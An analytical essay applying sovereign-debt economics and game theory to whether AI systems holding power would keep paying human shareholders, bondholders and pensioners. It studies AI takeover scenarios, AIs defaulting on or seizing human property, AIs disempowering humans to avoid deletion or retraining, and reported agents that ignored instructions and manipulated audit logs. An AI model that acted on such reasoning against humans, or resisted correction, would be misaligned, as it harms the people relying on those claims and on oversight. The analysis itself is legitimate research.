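# Whether an AI-run economy would have reasons to honor human financial claims

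## What would it mean for an AI-run economy to honor human claims?

An AI-run economy is one in which AI systems do nearly all the work and make nearly all business decisions, regardless of who formally owns the assets. No such economy exists yet, but economists have begun to model one, and in some of their models wages shrink to almost nothing as a share of total income. Restrepo (2025) models the extreme case, in which computers can perform all economically valuable work. A person's wage then settles at the cost of the computing power that would do the same job, and labor's share of national income falls towards zero. Nearly all income goes to those who hold claims on what the economy produces.

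Human claims are the shares, bonds, pensions and other rights that entitle humans to part of the economy's output. The payer is whoever can in fact decide whether humans receive that part: one AI, a coalition of AIs, or a government that AIs run. The question is whether the payer would have reasons to keep paying people who no longer supply any labor or capital it needs.

### What a share, a bond and a pension promise

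A share is part ownership of a company. Its holder can usually vote at the company's meetings, receives a portion of any dividend the company declares, and, if the company closes, receives a portion of whatever remains after all other claims are paid. The company does not owe shareholders a fixed amount on a fixed date, so directors who declare no dividend have usually broken no promise. The shareholders' main remedies are to replace the directors or sell their shares.

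A bond is a loan that the lender can sell to someone else. The borrower promises to pay stated interest on stated dates and to repay the original sum at the end. A borrower who fails to pay a debt on the agreed terms is in default, which normally gives the holder the right to sue.

A pension is a promise of income from retirement until death. Some schemes hold a fund of shares and bonds, so the pensioner depends on both the scheme and the companies and governments that issued those assets. Many state pensions instead pay current retirees from current taxes or contributions. These depend mostly on a law, which a later legislature can change.

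All of these are entries in somebody's records, and their worth depends on a later act, such as a board voting a dividend, a treasury sending interest, or a fund paying pensions. Whoever controls that act must either choose to perform it or be compelled to. The same is true of keeping the asset, since a government can expropriate shares or land, taking them without full compensation. In a country with working courts, compulsion is so routine that holders seldom think about it.

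### Debts that no court can collect

Government borrowing from foreigners is the obvious example of debt without that compulsion, and most states still pay most of the time. A court in New York or London can rule against a state that has stopped paying, but most of what the state owns is inside its own borders, where the court can't seize it, and legal immunity protects much of the rest.

Economists explain this by what a defaulter would lose. Lenders may refuse it new loans or charge more for them. Trade may fall as foreign partners and the banks that finance them pull back. Creditors may seize collateral (assets pledged against the debt) or other property within their reach. The default may also hurt the defaulter's own economy, where banks and pension funds often hold the same bonds. When such losses outweigh the gain from not paying, the promise is self-enforcing, meaning the debtor keeps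 it without an outside enforcer.

The comparison helps because an AI payer, like a sovereign state, might have no court above it. But the four incentives may not fully carry over, because they work on governments that want foreign loans and goods, and an AI payer may want neither from humans.

### Who could compel the payer?

Human states may keep the power to compel AI-run firms. They could then enforce human claims through ordinary law. A court would order payment, and if the AI in charge of the firm refused, officials would freeze the firm's accounts or shut the AI down. This is roughly the situation in late 2026. Humans own the firms, directly or through funds, governments and other firms, and in the United States an AI system cannot own property in its own right.

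According to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), US law does not recognize AI systems as persons with their own rights and duties, and legislators in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to keep it that way. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs. Tennessee's April 2026 law excludes AI, software and "any type of machine" from the word "person" (FastDemocracy, *Tennessee House Bill 849*, 2025). A Kentucky state representative announced a similar bill in September (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026). Since AIs already had no rights, these laws change little immediately and mainly prevent judges from granting AIs rights in the future.

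*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" whose daily affairs an AI agent would manage. (Nay runs Norm Ai, which encodes law into AI systems; Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.) The company could hold property, sue and take on debts at the agent's direction. Under the proposal, the company would own the assets, although the local broadcaster WHYY, in *‘Not putting brakes on’*, describes the agent itself as able to own them. The company would have a single member, either a person or another entity, much like a shareholder. The bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027, as the law firm Fasken noted in *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026).

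Such a company would separate decision-making from ownership more sharply than existing firms do, but humans would still have formal power to compel it. Officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it. The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would require an applicant to swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate its agent. The oath is useful only if the applicant really has that ability. Fasken mentions recent reports of agents that ignored instructions and manipulated audit logs, and asks how anyone would verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, call the present legal position "unstable" because Delaware's plan would in practice give an AI agent the rights of a corporation.

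Incentives start to matter when humans can no longer enforce the law. Many AIs may come to hold decisive power, together running the firms, courts and armed forces. No human court could then order payment, although each AI would still have to consider how the others might respond. Alternatively, a single AI, or a group acting as one, may hold all of that power, and no rival AI could punish it for refusing to pay. In both cases, company registers might still list humans as the owners, but they would receive money only if the payer chose to honor the listing.

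### The dispute over secure ownership

Much economic writing about full automation doesn't reach this point, because it takes ownership as given. Even *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel about who will own capital once machines can do all the work, makes this assumption.

Up to now, they argue, capital and labor have complemented each other. Extra tools add little when there are too few workers to use them, so as the rich accumulate capital, its return falls and wages rise. Machines that replace workers outright end this effect. The share of income that goes to capital, historically 20 to 40 percent in developed countries, then rises towards 100 percent, and people's incomes come to depend on how much capital they own, which is very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has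 everything, the United States scores 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

Trammell and Patel expect that if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no wealth shocks, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return after full automation, the Gini coefficient for income would settle at a very high level, such as 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. In practice, the rich save more and earn more on their savings, so inequality would keep rising. Without a steep tax on capital, which they think would need international coordination, almost everything would end up belonging to the people who were wealthiest at the transition or their heirs.

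The argument assumes secure ownership in its second condition, the absence of wealth shocks. Trammell and Patel mention two such shocks, large wars and spendthrift heirs, and think AI could make both rarer by locking in a more stable world or by helping the dead control what they leave behind. They never discuss the possibility that AIs take the property. They describe even the entrepreneurs of the automated economy as "pieces of capital, owned and passed down".

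The essay also discusses whether ordinary people would keep some power over the state. It concedes that a ruling elite with a robotic army could put down revolts without popular support. But it argues that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and that the ability to destroy may remain widespread. One commenter replies, somewhat persuasively, that engineered diseases threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that a state that could be blackmailed with them has a motive to keep fewer free humans around.

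The same commenter expects AIs to end up owning most capital in any case, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital and AIs will know better than humans which to hold. Payers could then honor every human claim in full while the human share of all capital fell towards zero. Honoring a claim only means paying what its terms provide, and those terms seldom guarantee a constant share of the economy.

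Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, makes a more general objection and names Trammell's essay in a footnote as one of his targets. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do whatever human workers do.) He complains that economists change the parameters of their models but keep the structure. Most of these models assume well-defined and enforced property rights. In practice, a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or a corporation, and enforcement depends on the state's monopoly on violence, its capacity to monitor people, and its will to act. Communist, colonial and despotic regimes have shown that property depends on power even when everyone involved is human, so assuming that property is stable also means assuming something about who governs.

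Kulveit also argues that if a forecast rests on ten assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, and an error in any one can flip the result, the forecast holds in only 0.6 percent of cases (0.6^10). This is a fair warning, but the calculation takes the assumptions as independent and tells us little about any one of them. At those odds, property would still be more likely than not to stay secure. In a discussion of the post, someone who appears to be Kulveit gives the central assumptions of Trammell's essay about a one in a hundred chance, without showing a calculation.

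Kulveit accepts narrow models if their assumptions are clearly marked. Trammell and Patel partly meet this standard, since they say they are exploring what follows from one model of inequality and list their conditions. Yet they also advise readers who want a share of the future to start accumulating capital as early as possible, which is good advice only if whoever owes the returns on that capital keeps paying. Kulveit establishes that the assumption of secure ownership needs an argument, but he does not show that ownership would fail.

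### The condition for paying

An argument that an AI-run economy would have an incentive to honor human claims has to start from what the payer would lose by refusing. Let C be the yearly cost of paying the claims and L the yearly loss from refusing to pay them. The payer honors the claims if L is at least as large as C. Both amounts are as the payer judges them, so L excludes any loss that it does not expect or does not mind. This condition covers only incentives, and an AI might also pay when C exceeds L because its makers had trained it to keep promises.

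In an illustrative economy with no growth, output is 1,000 a year and human claims cost the payer 50 a year. The payer will keep paying only if refusing would cost it at least 50 a year, or 5 percent of output. If it would lose 20 in trade and 10 in seized assets, its total loss, L, is 30, and it comes out 20 ahead by refusing. The same loss would be enough to protect claims that cost only 25.

The 50 is a net transfer, which is what claimants receive in a year minus what they newly lend or invest. If humans receive 80 and put 30 back, the payer's cost is 50. This matters a good deal if humans still own everything on paper, because under full automation almost the whole 1,000 would then be their income. A cost of 50 would mean that they took out 5 percent and left the rest invested. If they took out 400, the losses from refusal would have to reach 400 to justify paying, so a burden of 5 percent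 is a fairly easy test to pass.

An interest rate lets us compare one-time losses with yearly ones. At 5 percent, losing 1,000 once is equivalent to losing 50 every year forever. So if the payer owes 5 percent of its output each year, a default that wiped out one full year's output and did no further harm would leave it no better or worse off.

With many AIs in power, it also matters who bears the loss. Suppose that ten AIs each owe humans 5 a year, and that if one refuses to pay, it loses 3 and the other nine lose a total of 9. The AI that refuses gains 2, although the ten together lose 7. A single AI running the whole economy would weigh the full loss of 12 against the 5 it saved, and would pay. The ten could get the same result only if the other nine imposed a penalty of at least 2 on any AI that refused.

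## Would AIs still need to borrow from humans?

Economists have studied the loss of credit more than any other loss from sovereign default. An AI payer would face this loss only if it expected to need human savings.

### Repaying to keep access to loans

Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, explain repayment with the example of a country that lives off its harvest. Without loans, people would eat little when the crop fails, so the government borrows in bad years and repays in good ones. Food is worth more to hungry people than to well-fed ones, so the country gains from this even after paying interest. If the government doesn't repay, lenders can refuse to lend to it again. In a good year, it therefore weighs the money it would keep by not repaying against having no credit in all the later bad years.

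The gain from defaulting grows with the size of the loan, while the loss from exclusion does not. Lenders who understand the borrower will lend no more than the amount at which the two are equal. Suppose that access to credit is worth 4 a year to a government and that interest is 5 percent. Losing access forever would cost the government 80, so it will repay anything up to 80. Eaton, Gersovitz and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Pure Theory of Country Risk*, derive the largest safe loan as the penalty divided by one plus the interest rate, which here is about 76. In this simple version nobody defaults. If lenders could impose no penalty, they would make no loans.

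A country whose income swings widely has more to lose from being shut out of credit, so its borrowing ceiling is higher. This is less clear when the swings are unpredictable, because a long run of bad years may tempt the government to default. *Sovereign Debt* (Aguiar and Amador, 2013) reviews data in which output was on average 1.6 percentage points below trend when a default began, but more than a third of the 169 defaults began with income at or above trend.

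The threat of exclusion from future borrowing does not deter a government that plans to borrow for a while and then never again. Eaton and Gersovitz expect such a government to borrow eagerly while its new loans exceed its repayments, and to repudiate its debts as soon as it would have to pay out more than it receives, so rational lenders would never lend to it. They add that fast-growing countries may have less incentive to repay, because they don't expect to need new loans once they reach that point.

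A fast-growing AI-run economy may resemble a fast-growing country. According to Aguiar and Amador, countries with above-average growth have tended to export capital, largely because their governments pay down debt or accumulate foreign assets. But private borrowers in those countries take more foreign money as the economy grows, so growth alone doesn't end the demand for outside savings.

### A defaulter that saves instead

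Eaton and Gersovitz's argument depends on what a defaulter can do with the money it keeps. A government that refuses to repay in a good year could save the money for the next bad one, and then it would not need a lender. They thought creditors would probably confiscate savings held abroad, leaving the defaulter with gold or projects such as irrigation dams.

Bulow and Rogoff (1989) argue in *Sovereign Debt* that a reputation for repayment cannot by itself support any lending to a small country if the country can still save safely after defaulting. Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe (1997) give a simple proof in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Quarterly Review*, using the example of a government with a project that needs money every second year and pays off in the years between.

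Suppose the project costs 100 and yields 130 a year later, and interest is 5 percent. A government that borrows the 100 and repays 105 has 25 left to spend. If it refuses to repay, it keeps the whole 130. It can put 95.24 in a foreign bank and spend 34.76. A year later the deposit has grown to 100, which pays for the next project without a loan. The government can repeat this forever, spending 34.76 every second year instead of 25. Refusing is better at any positive interest rate, so a more patient government would make the same choice.

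In Bulow and Rogoff's working paper of the same title (1988), the proof covers any pattern of income and repayment. Let D be the market value of all the repayments that lenders still expect, and W the market value of everything the country will ever produce. D cannot exceed W, so D/W has an upper limit, k. When D/W reaches k, the country stops paying. It then buys insurance contracts and other assets abroad, paying in advance, and arranges them to pay out kW − D in each later year, where D is what the debt would have been if it had kept paying. Since D/W never exceeds k, this amount is never negative, so the country never has to borrow.

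Each year the country needs to add only what it would have paid its lenders, minus k times that year's output. If k were 10 percent, it would have the same protection against bad years as before, plus an extra 10 percent of its output to spend. Any k above zero therefore gives the country a reason to default at some point. Lenders can work this out too, so they lend nothing.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

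- The borrower is too small to affect world interest rates, and many investors compete for its business. If one lender were costly to replace, reputation could support debt up to the cost of switching.
- A defaulter can still hold assets abroad at the market rate of return, and its old creditors can't seize them.
- Whoever sells it those assets will keep the promise, because courts in the seller's country would enforce it.
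- The assets can pay out on roughly the same events as the loan contract did, such as a crop failure or a fall in export prices.
- W is finite. Bulow and Rogoff include this to rule out a borrower that repays every old loan from a larger new one forever.
- A default damages only the borrower's reputation for repaying loans.

Bulow and Rogoff think that lenders get countries to repay by relying on legal and political power in the lenders' own countries, which lets them obstruct a defaulter's trade or seize its property. A country can then owe up to the value of those penalties, and a good reputation doesn't raise that limit. They also cite historians who found that poor countries' access to credit had depended on the size of their economies and trade, and apparently not on their repayment records.

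A single AI running the whole economy would not satisfy the first assumption, because it would not be small and would have no foreign bank to save with. But it could use the payments it withheld to build power plants and data centers, and keep what they produce. These would insure it less flexibly than a financial contract, because the same shock might hit all its machines at once. If many AIs ran the economy, one that defaulted might also save with the others.

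### What rentiers lend back

Rentiers, people who live on income from property rather than work, are also limited as lenders because when their whole income comes from the payer, they can lend only what the payer has just given them. The harvest country borrows from foreigners who have income of their own, so they can send food it lacks in a bad year.

Suppose humans hold bonds worth 400 in the same economy, which produces 1,000 a year, does not grow, and has an interest rate of 5 percent. Each year they receive 50, of which 20 is interest and 30 is repayment from maturing bonds. They spend the 20 and put the 30 into new bonds, so their holdings stay at 400 and the payer makes a net transfer of 20 a year.

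If the payer refuses to pay and humans never lend again, the payer loses 30 a year in new loans but keeps 50 a year in payments, a gain of 20 every year. At 5 percent interest, this gain is worth 400, which equals the value of the human claims. Reinvesting more would not give humans much leverage. If they lent back 45 a year, the payer would still gain 5 a year by refusing. The threat to stop lending matters only if humans lend at least as much as they receive, which leaves them nothing from their claims to live on.

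The payer could gain by refusing to pay even if it relied on loans from humans in bad years. Suppose good and bad years alternate, and the payer pays humans a net 60 in good years and receives a net 20 from them in bad years. The net transfer still averages 20 a year, but the payer might now have more to lose because it values the loans. Bulow and Rogoff's argument applies directly. The payer can refuse to pay in a good year, save 19 of the 60 to have 20 available a year later, and keep the other 41. Humans have no other income, so they would also have had to store that 20 somewhere, and the payer could presumably store it just as well.

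According to Eaton and colleagues, the threat of exclusion from credit deters default only while there is always some possibility of future transfers in both directions. If the parties can foresee a point after which money will flow only from debtor to creditor, the debtor will refuse to pay once that point arrives. A rentier class that intends to live on its claims forever would depend on this kind of one-way flow.

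When many AIs run the economy, a single firm could still have a reason to keep human savers' trust. A young firm, for example, might raise 10 from them while paying them 2, for a net inflow of 8. But if firms as a whole pay humans a net 20, the other firms must pay a net 28. The threat to stop lending is strongest against the firms that contribute least to human income. Even the young firm could borrow from AI savers instead if they offered the same terms.

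Governments that default usually pay something in the end. In the studies that Aguiar and Amador review, investors lost 30 to 40 percent and negotiations took eight years, on average. One reason for governments to settle is that they hope to borrow again. An AI payer that never expected to borrow from humans would not have this reason.

### Reputation with workers and other partners

Bulow and Rogoff themselves acknowledged that a default might damage more than a borrower's standing with lenders. Cole and Kehoe (1997) argue in *Models of Sovereign Debt* that if a government looks untrustworthy in one relationship, its partners in other relationships will distrust it too. For example, a foreign oil company might walk away from talks over a drilling lease when it learns that the government has cheated its bankers.

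Their *Quarterly Review* article models this with a government that also hires labor. The government pays workers after they have done the work, so they too have to trust it. If it cheats either bankers or workers, no banker lends to it and no worker works for it again.

Suppose that each worker produces 3 a year for a wage of 2, and that interest is 5 percent. The government gains 1 a year from each worker, and losing that gain from next year onward would cost it 20 in today's terms. If it defaults on its debt and withholds wages at the same time, it saves this year's wage of 2 per worker, so each worker gives it a reason to repay up to 18 of debt. The most debt it has reason to repay therefore falls from 180 with ten workers to zero with none.

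Cole and Kehoe's argument is hard to use in support of human claims, because an AI-run economy would need almost no human labor. The argument doesn't depend on labor specifically, but it does require a relationship with lasting benefits. They point out that cooperation on a single space station would not work, because once the station is built, neither partner has anything more to gain from the other's trust, and the incentive to repay disappears.

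The lasting relationship might be with other AIs. An AI that cheats humans could lose AI partners who conclude that it will cheat them as well. The model does not settle whether they would conclude this. Cole and Kehoe show that the same economy can also end up in a state where workers care only about unpaid wages and bankers only about unpaid loans. In that state, the government keeps its workers, but nobody lends to it. AIs could likewise distinguish between debts to humans and debts to each other.

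In *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, Kletzer and Wright (1998) reject a different assumption, that a defaulter can find someone trustworthy to save with. In their model, no court enforces contracts against either borrowers or lenders. Goods can't be stored from one period to the next, so a borrower who wants to save must give its surplus to someone else, with no guarantee of getting it back.

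If the borrower defaults and turns to a rival lender, the other lenders make it profitable for the borrower to cheat the rival too. Kletzer and Wright call this cheating the cheater. Rivals who foresee it refuse to deal with the borrower. The original relationship stops until the defaulter pays the other side enough to give it the gains from resuming. This temporary punishment is more believable than permanent exclusion, which both sides would want to abandon as soon as it started. It also fits the frequent renegotiation in sovereign lending.

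AIs might sustain credit in this way without a court to enforce it. But in Kletzer and Wright's model, lenders have a steady income that they can use to help the borrower in bad years, and each party must always expect to gain from continuing. An AI would get no such gain from paying rentiers who have nothing to offer in bad years. The model also assumes that goods can't be stored, but an AI that can turn its surplus into machines under its own control doesn't need to trust anyone with its savings. The model therefore implies that AIs would have a reason to honor loans that insure them against each other's bad years, but this reason doesn't extend to supporting humans.

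### Debt that nobody ever pays down

Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2009), in *Bubbles and Self‐Enforcing Debt*, keep the assumption that a defaulter loses only the ability to borrow, but still find that debt can be sustained. In their model, a borrower's debt limit grows just fast enough for it to repay each old loan with a new one. The borrower never has to make a net payment, so it gains nothing by defaulting. This works only if interest rates are low enough.

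Suppose a payer owes 400 at 5 percent interest and the economy also grows by 5 percent a year. Next year it owes 420, which it can repay with a new loan, and the debt stays the same share of output. The payer can do this forever. If the interest rate were higher than the growth rate, the debt would outgrow the economy and lenders would eventually have to stop lending. Bulow and Rogoff excluded perpetual rollover by assuming that the value of all future output is finite, which requires the interest rate to be higher than the growth rate. When it is not, that value is infinite and their proof fails.

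To keep a debt at a constant share of output, the payer must make a yearly net payment equal to the debt multiplied by the difference between interest and growth. On claims of 400, the amounts are:

| Interest rate | Growth rate | Net payment to humans per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0% | 20 |
| 5% | 3% | 8 |
| 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 3% | 5% | −8 |

In the last row, humans must lend the payer 8 a year more than they receive. Rollover removes the payer's motive to default by removing the net transfer to humans. Without that transfer, humans as a group can't live on their claims as long as those claims keep their share of the economy. An individual still can, by selling bonds, but if the buyer is human, the buyer gives up as much spending as the seller gains.

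Humans could instead sell some of their claims to AIs. Suppose that interest and growth are both 5 percent and that each year humans sell 2 percent of their holdings and spend the proceeds. They would spend 8 in the first year and about 140 a year after a century, by which time their remaining claims would have shrunk to 13 percent of their original share of the economy. This would be a decent living, and it wouldn't require the payer to want to borrow from humans. But AIs would have to want somewhere to keep their savings and expect other AIs to buy the claims from them later. If AIs could cancel the human-held claims, they would no longer have to buy them.

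Interest would probably not be so low, either. In an economy where capital earns all the income, capital grows at its rate of return multiplied by the share of income that owners reinvest. If the return is 20 percent and owners reinvest nine-tenths of it, growth is 18 percent, two points below the return. Growth equals the return only if nobody consumes anything. Bonds could pay less than machines, since savers often accept a lower return for safety, but only if someone in the economy wants safety that much.

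Land complicates this further because it competes with debt as a place to keep savings. If its rents grow faster than the interest rate, the sum of all future rents has no finite value. *Land and Infinite Debt Rollover* (2025) derives conditions under which land must carry a bubble, meaning a price higher than its rents justify, and the bubble makes it possible to roll debt over forever. These conditions can arise when people who will earn much less in old age than in youth create a strong demand for saving. AIs don't retire, so it is unclear where that demand would come from. Humans without wages might badly want to save, but they could save only out of what the payer gave them.

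### How long will AI investment need human savings?

AI companies now use large amounts of human savings. After first-quarter earnings in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a Financial Times count that put planned capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion for the year, up 77 percent from $410 billion in 2025. Some have since raised their plans. Fortune reported in July that Amazon intended to spend $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported a range of $195 billion to $205 billion for Alphabet. Much of this money goes into data centers for AI.

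Outside fundraising also continues. In late September, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The $30 billion is roughly 2 percent of the company's value and about 4 percent of the four larger firms' planned spending. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because it leaves out bonds, bank loans and money raised by other AI companies.

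The threat to stop lending affects these two sources of money differently. OpenAI has to persuade investors to provide new money, and they can refuse. A profitable firm can pay for a data center out of retained earnings. Those earnings are human savings too, since people ultimately own most of the shares, but the firm can spend them without asking shareholders for new money. If AIs ran the firm and human shareholders could no longer replace its directors, the shareholders couldn't withhold those earnings. So the incentive to preserve human trust could weaken well before humans stopped being the formal source of the money.

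The date when AI firms stop wanting human savings matters less than whether people can foresee it. Suppose everyone knows that 2050 is the last year in which the firms will want those savings. In 2050 the firms have no later loans to lose, so they refuse to repay whatever is due. Savers foresee this, and in 2049 they make no loan that comes due in 2050. But then the firms have nothing to lose by refusing to repay in 2049 either, and savers foresee that in 2048. Eaton and colleagues follow this reasoning back to the first period, where the threat of being cut off from future loans can't support any lending.

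If nobody knows when the need to borrow will end, the incentive to pay is weaker but doesn't disappear. Setting aside Bulow and Rogoff's objection for now, suppose that access to human savings is worth 10 a year to the payer and that interest is 5 percent. If the need never ends, keeping access is worth a payment of up to 200. With a 10 percent chance each year that the need ends, it is worth 60, and with a 50 percent chance, about 9. But if everyone is sure that the need will be gone by 2060, the same backward reasoning starts from 2060, even if the need might end much earlier.

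Uncertainty about whether the payer is honest can also prevent unraveling. Cole and Kehoe describe a version of their model with a fixed last period in which savers see a tiny chance that the government is honest, meaning that breaking a contract directly makes it worse off. An ordinary government then has a reason to imitate an honest one, because a single broken promise would reveal that it is not honest. As the number of periods grows, the outcome approaches that of the model with no end date. This version still requires the second relationship, with workers or some equally lasting partner.

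Neither kind of doubt protects a claim that is still outstanding when the need for human savings has clearly ended. Someone who is 30 today and expects a pension at 70 depends on the payer's incentives 40 years from now. The payer may also recognize the end of that need before its creditors do. It would then have a strong incentive to pay on time and borrow as much as humans would lend until the date it planned to stop paying.

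## Would AIs lose valuable trade if they stopped paying?

A government that never expects to borrow again may still want to export coffee and import machinery, so creditors who can interfere with that trade can still pressure it to repay.

### Paying to keep exports moving

Bulow and Rogoff thought that lenders rely on threats of this kind rather than on reputation, and they modeled the threat to trade in a second 1989 paper, *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*. Suppose a country grows coffee worth 100 a year at home and 160 abroad. If creditors block its exports, it loses 60 a year, so it would pay up to 60 a year to prevent that. The creditors gain nothing from blocking the exports, so they would accept less. The two sides bargain, and the more patient one gets the larger share of the 60. If they are equally patient, the country pays 30 a year, which supports a debt of 600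 at 5 percent interest. If the country owes 1,000, its creditors will have to write off the other 400.

An AI payer could probably hold out longer than human rentiers, who would lose their whole income during a standoff while the payer lost only some of its trade. Humans could block trade between AIs only while human governments still controlled ports, courts or payment systems. Without that control, they could withhold only their own goods and labor, and the payer would lose at most what it gained from buying them.

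### How much trade do defaulters lose?

Rose (2005), in *One Reason Countries Pay Their Debts*, used fifty years of trade data from more than 150 countries to estimate how much trade debtors lose after defaulting. He used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and distance apart. His proxy for default was a debt renegotiation at the Paris Club, an informal group of creditor governments. After a renegotiation, trade between the debtor and its creditors was about 8 percent a year lower than the model would otherwise predict, and the shortfall lasted around 15 years.

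A loss of that size would give the payer little reason to honor human claims. Suppose the payer gains 50 a year from trading with humans, which is just enough to justify paying claims that cost it 50 a year. If default cut this trade by 8 percent, the payer would lose about 4 a year. At 5 percent interest, 15 years of such losses are worth about 42 today, whereas never paying the claims again is worth 1,000. Trade could protect the claims only if default ended nearly all of that trade.

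It is also unclear that creditors cause the decline. Martinez and Sandleris (2011), in *Is It Punishment?*, reasoned that if creditors were punishing a defaulter, its trade with them should fall more than its trade with other countries. They also found that trade declines after defaults, but did not find a larger decline with creditor countries. The cause may instead be a recession at home, or banks withdrawing the credit that importers and exporters use. An AI payer that refused only human claims might avoid both if other AIs kept financing its trade.

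### Salib and Goldstein's case for trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that trade could give AIs a lasting reason to leave humans alone. Salib is a law professor and Goldstein a philosopher. They consider AIs that are roughly as capable as humans and have somewhat different goals. Under present law, a company can delete or retrain such an AI, which gives the AI a reason to disempower humans before they act. Humans can foresee this, so they have a reason to act first. The article represents the choice with these payoffs:

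| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if neither attacked. A contract not to attack would be useless, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it.

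Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. AIs and humans could then make small deals, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. Without a court, each deal is a prisoner's dilemma. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets a payoff of 5 and leaves the partner with nothing, while two honest traders get 3 each. If courts make the cheater pay damages, cheating yields only 2, so both sides prefer to keep the bargain.

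An attack on a peaceful opponent still brings 5,000, but it ends all further trade. At 3 per deal, 1,667 deals bring in more than 5,000, so each side does better by continuing to trade if it expects the other to do the same. If either side expects an attack, it should still attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, to signal that they mean to cooperate.

The article is about violence rather than debt, but the same gains from trade might deter AIs from defaulting if humans stopped trading with those that refused to honor their claims.

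The figure of 1,667 deals treats a gain in the distant future as equal to one today. The article acknowledges this in a footnote and suggests that discounting would generally just mean more deals were needed, but no number of deals is enough if they come too slowly. With one deal a year and interest at 5 percent, an endless series of gains of 3 is worth only about 60 today. To be worth 5,000, trade would have to bring in about 250 a year, which would take more than 80 deals a year.

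The model also leaves out what an attacker has already earned from trade. In the appendix, which uses smaller numbers, three rounds of cooperation bring a total of 12, and attacking a peaceful opponent in any round brings a total of 10. But an AI that had earned 8 in the first two rounds, and could keep it, would finish with 18 by attacking in the third. Only the prospect of enough further trade would give it a reason not to attack.

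Salib conceded much of this to Filan in the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*. He said a model with two players and no discount rate would be false in the real world and was meant to build intuition. He also agreed that if both sides could foresee a date in the near future when trade would stop being worthwhile, they would probably fight now. Lending unravels in the same way when everyone knows the last year in which a borrower will need loans.

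### Why an AI might hire someone it outperforms

Trade can continue indefinitely only if humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain better than AIs at some tasks for longer than many assume, perhaps because training data is scarce or robots' hands are clumsy. They don't expect this to last forever, so their long-run case relies on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a job if your time is more valuable elsewhere.

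Suppose an AI is limited by its computer chips, and that an hour of computing or of human work can produce either of two things:

| | Medicine | Repairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| **One hour of computing** | 100 doses | 10 |
| **One hour of human work** | 1 dose | 1 |

The AI is a hundred times better than humans at making medicine and ten times better at repairs. To do ten repairs itself, it must give up an hour of computing that could have made 100 doses. If it pays humans 40 doses for the repairs, it comes out 60 doses ahead. The humans spend ten hours in which they could have made 10 doses, so they come out 30 doses ahead.

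This works only because human workers don't use up chips. Salib and Goldstein point out that if energy were the bottleneck, an AI could do the repairs with less energy than a human needs to stay alive. It would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark." They add that a very capable AI might solve its energy shortage, perhaps with fusion reactors, and then be limited by chips instead.

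They also argue that trade with humans generally becomes more valuable as AIs become more capable, since an AI gives up more when it spends computing on minor jobs. That holds if the AI improves only at its most valuable work. If an hour of computing came to yield 200 doses but still only 10 repairs, the AI would give up 20 doses for each repair instead of 10, and it would pay humans more for repairs.

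But suppose the AI also learned to do 1,000 repairs an hour. It could then do a repair in the time it takes to make a fifth of a dose, so humans would do better to make medicine and trade it for repairs. They would still have a comparative advantage, now in medicine, but an hour of their work would save the AI only 1/200 of an hour of computing, down from a tenth. Comparative advantage means that humans will be relatively better at something, but it doesn't guarantee that their work will be worth much.

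Filan raised a similar worry, that wages might fall below what a person needs to survive. He added that explaining a task to a human might cost an AI more than doing it. Salib agreed that both could happen and said economists should study when they would.

In the article, he and Goldstein suggest ways to preserve the value of human work. People could learn skills that complement what AIs do, perhaps with the help of brain implants, and they could tell which skills to learn from the prices AIs offered. The law could also forbid AIs from improving at tasks where humans still had an advantage. But such a ban works only if someone can enforce it against AIs, so it could not protect human claims after humans had lost that power.

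### Trading with people or taking from them

Comparative advantage shows that both sides can do better by trading than by having nothing to do with each other. It assumes that each side keeps its own resources, so it can't show that trading is better than taking the other side's resources.

In the running example, human claims cost the payer 50 a year out of an output of 1,000. Suppose the payer also buys human goods and services for 200 a year, and the best AI substitutes would cost 230, so the trade saves it 30 a year. If it refuses to pay the claims and every human stops selling to it, it saves 50 and loses 30, for a net gain of 20 a year. The payer therefore has a reason to default even though the trade benefits both sides.

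Trade alone would protect the claims only if the substitutes cost at least 250. If human sellers raised their prices from 200 to 220, the substitutes would have to cost at least 270. Human workers and human claimants are therefore competing for the same gain from trade, and when workers negotiate higher pay, the payer has less reason to honor pensions and dividends.

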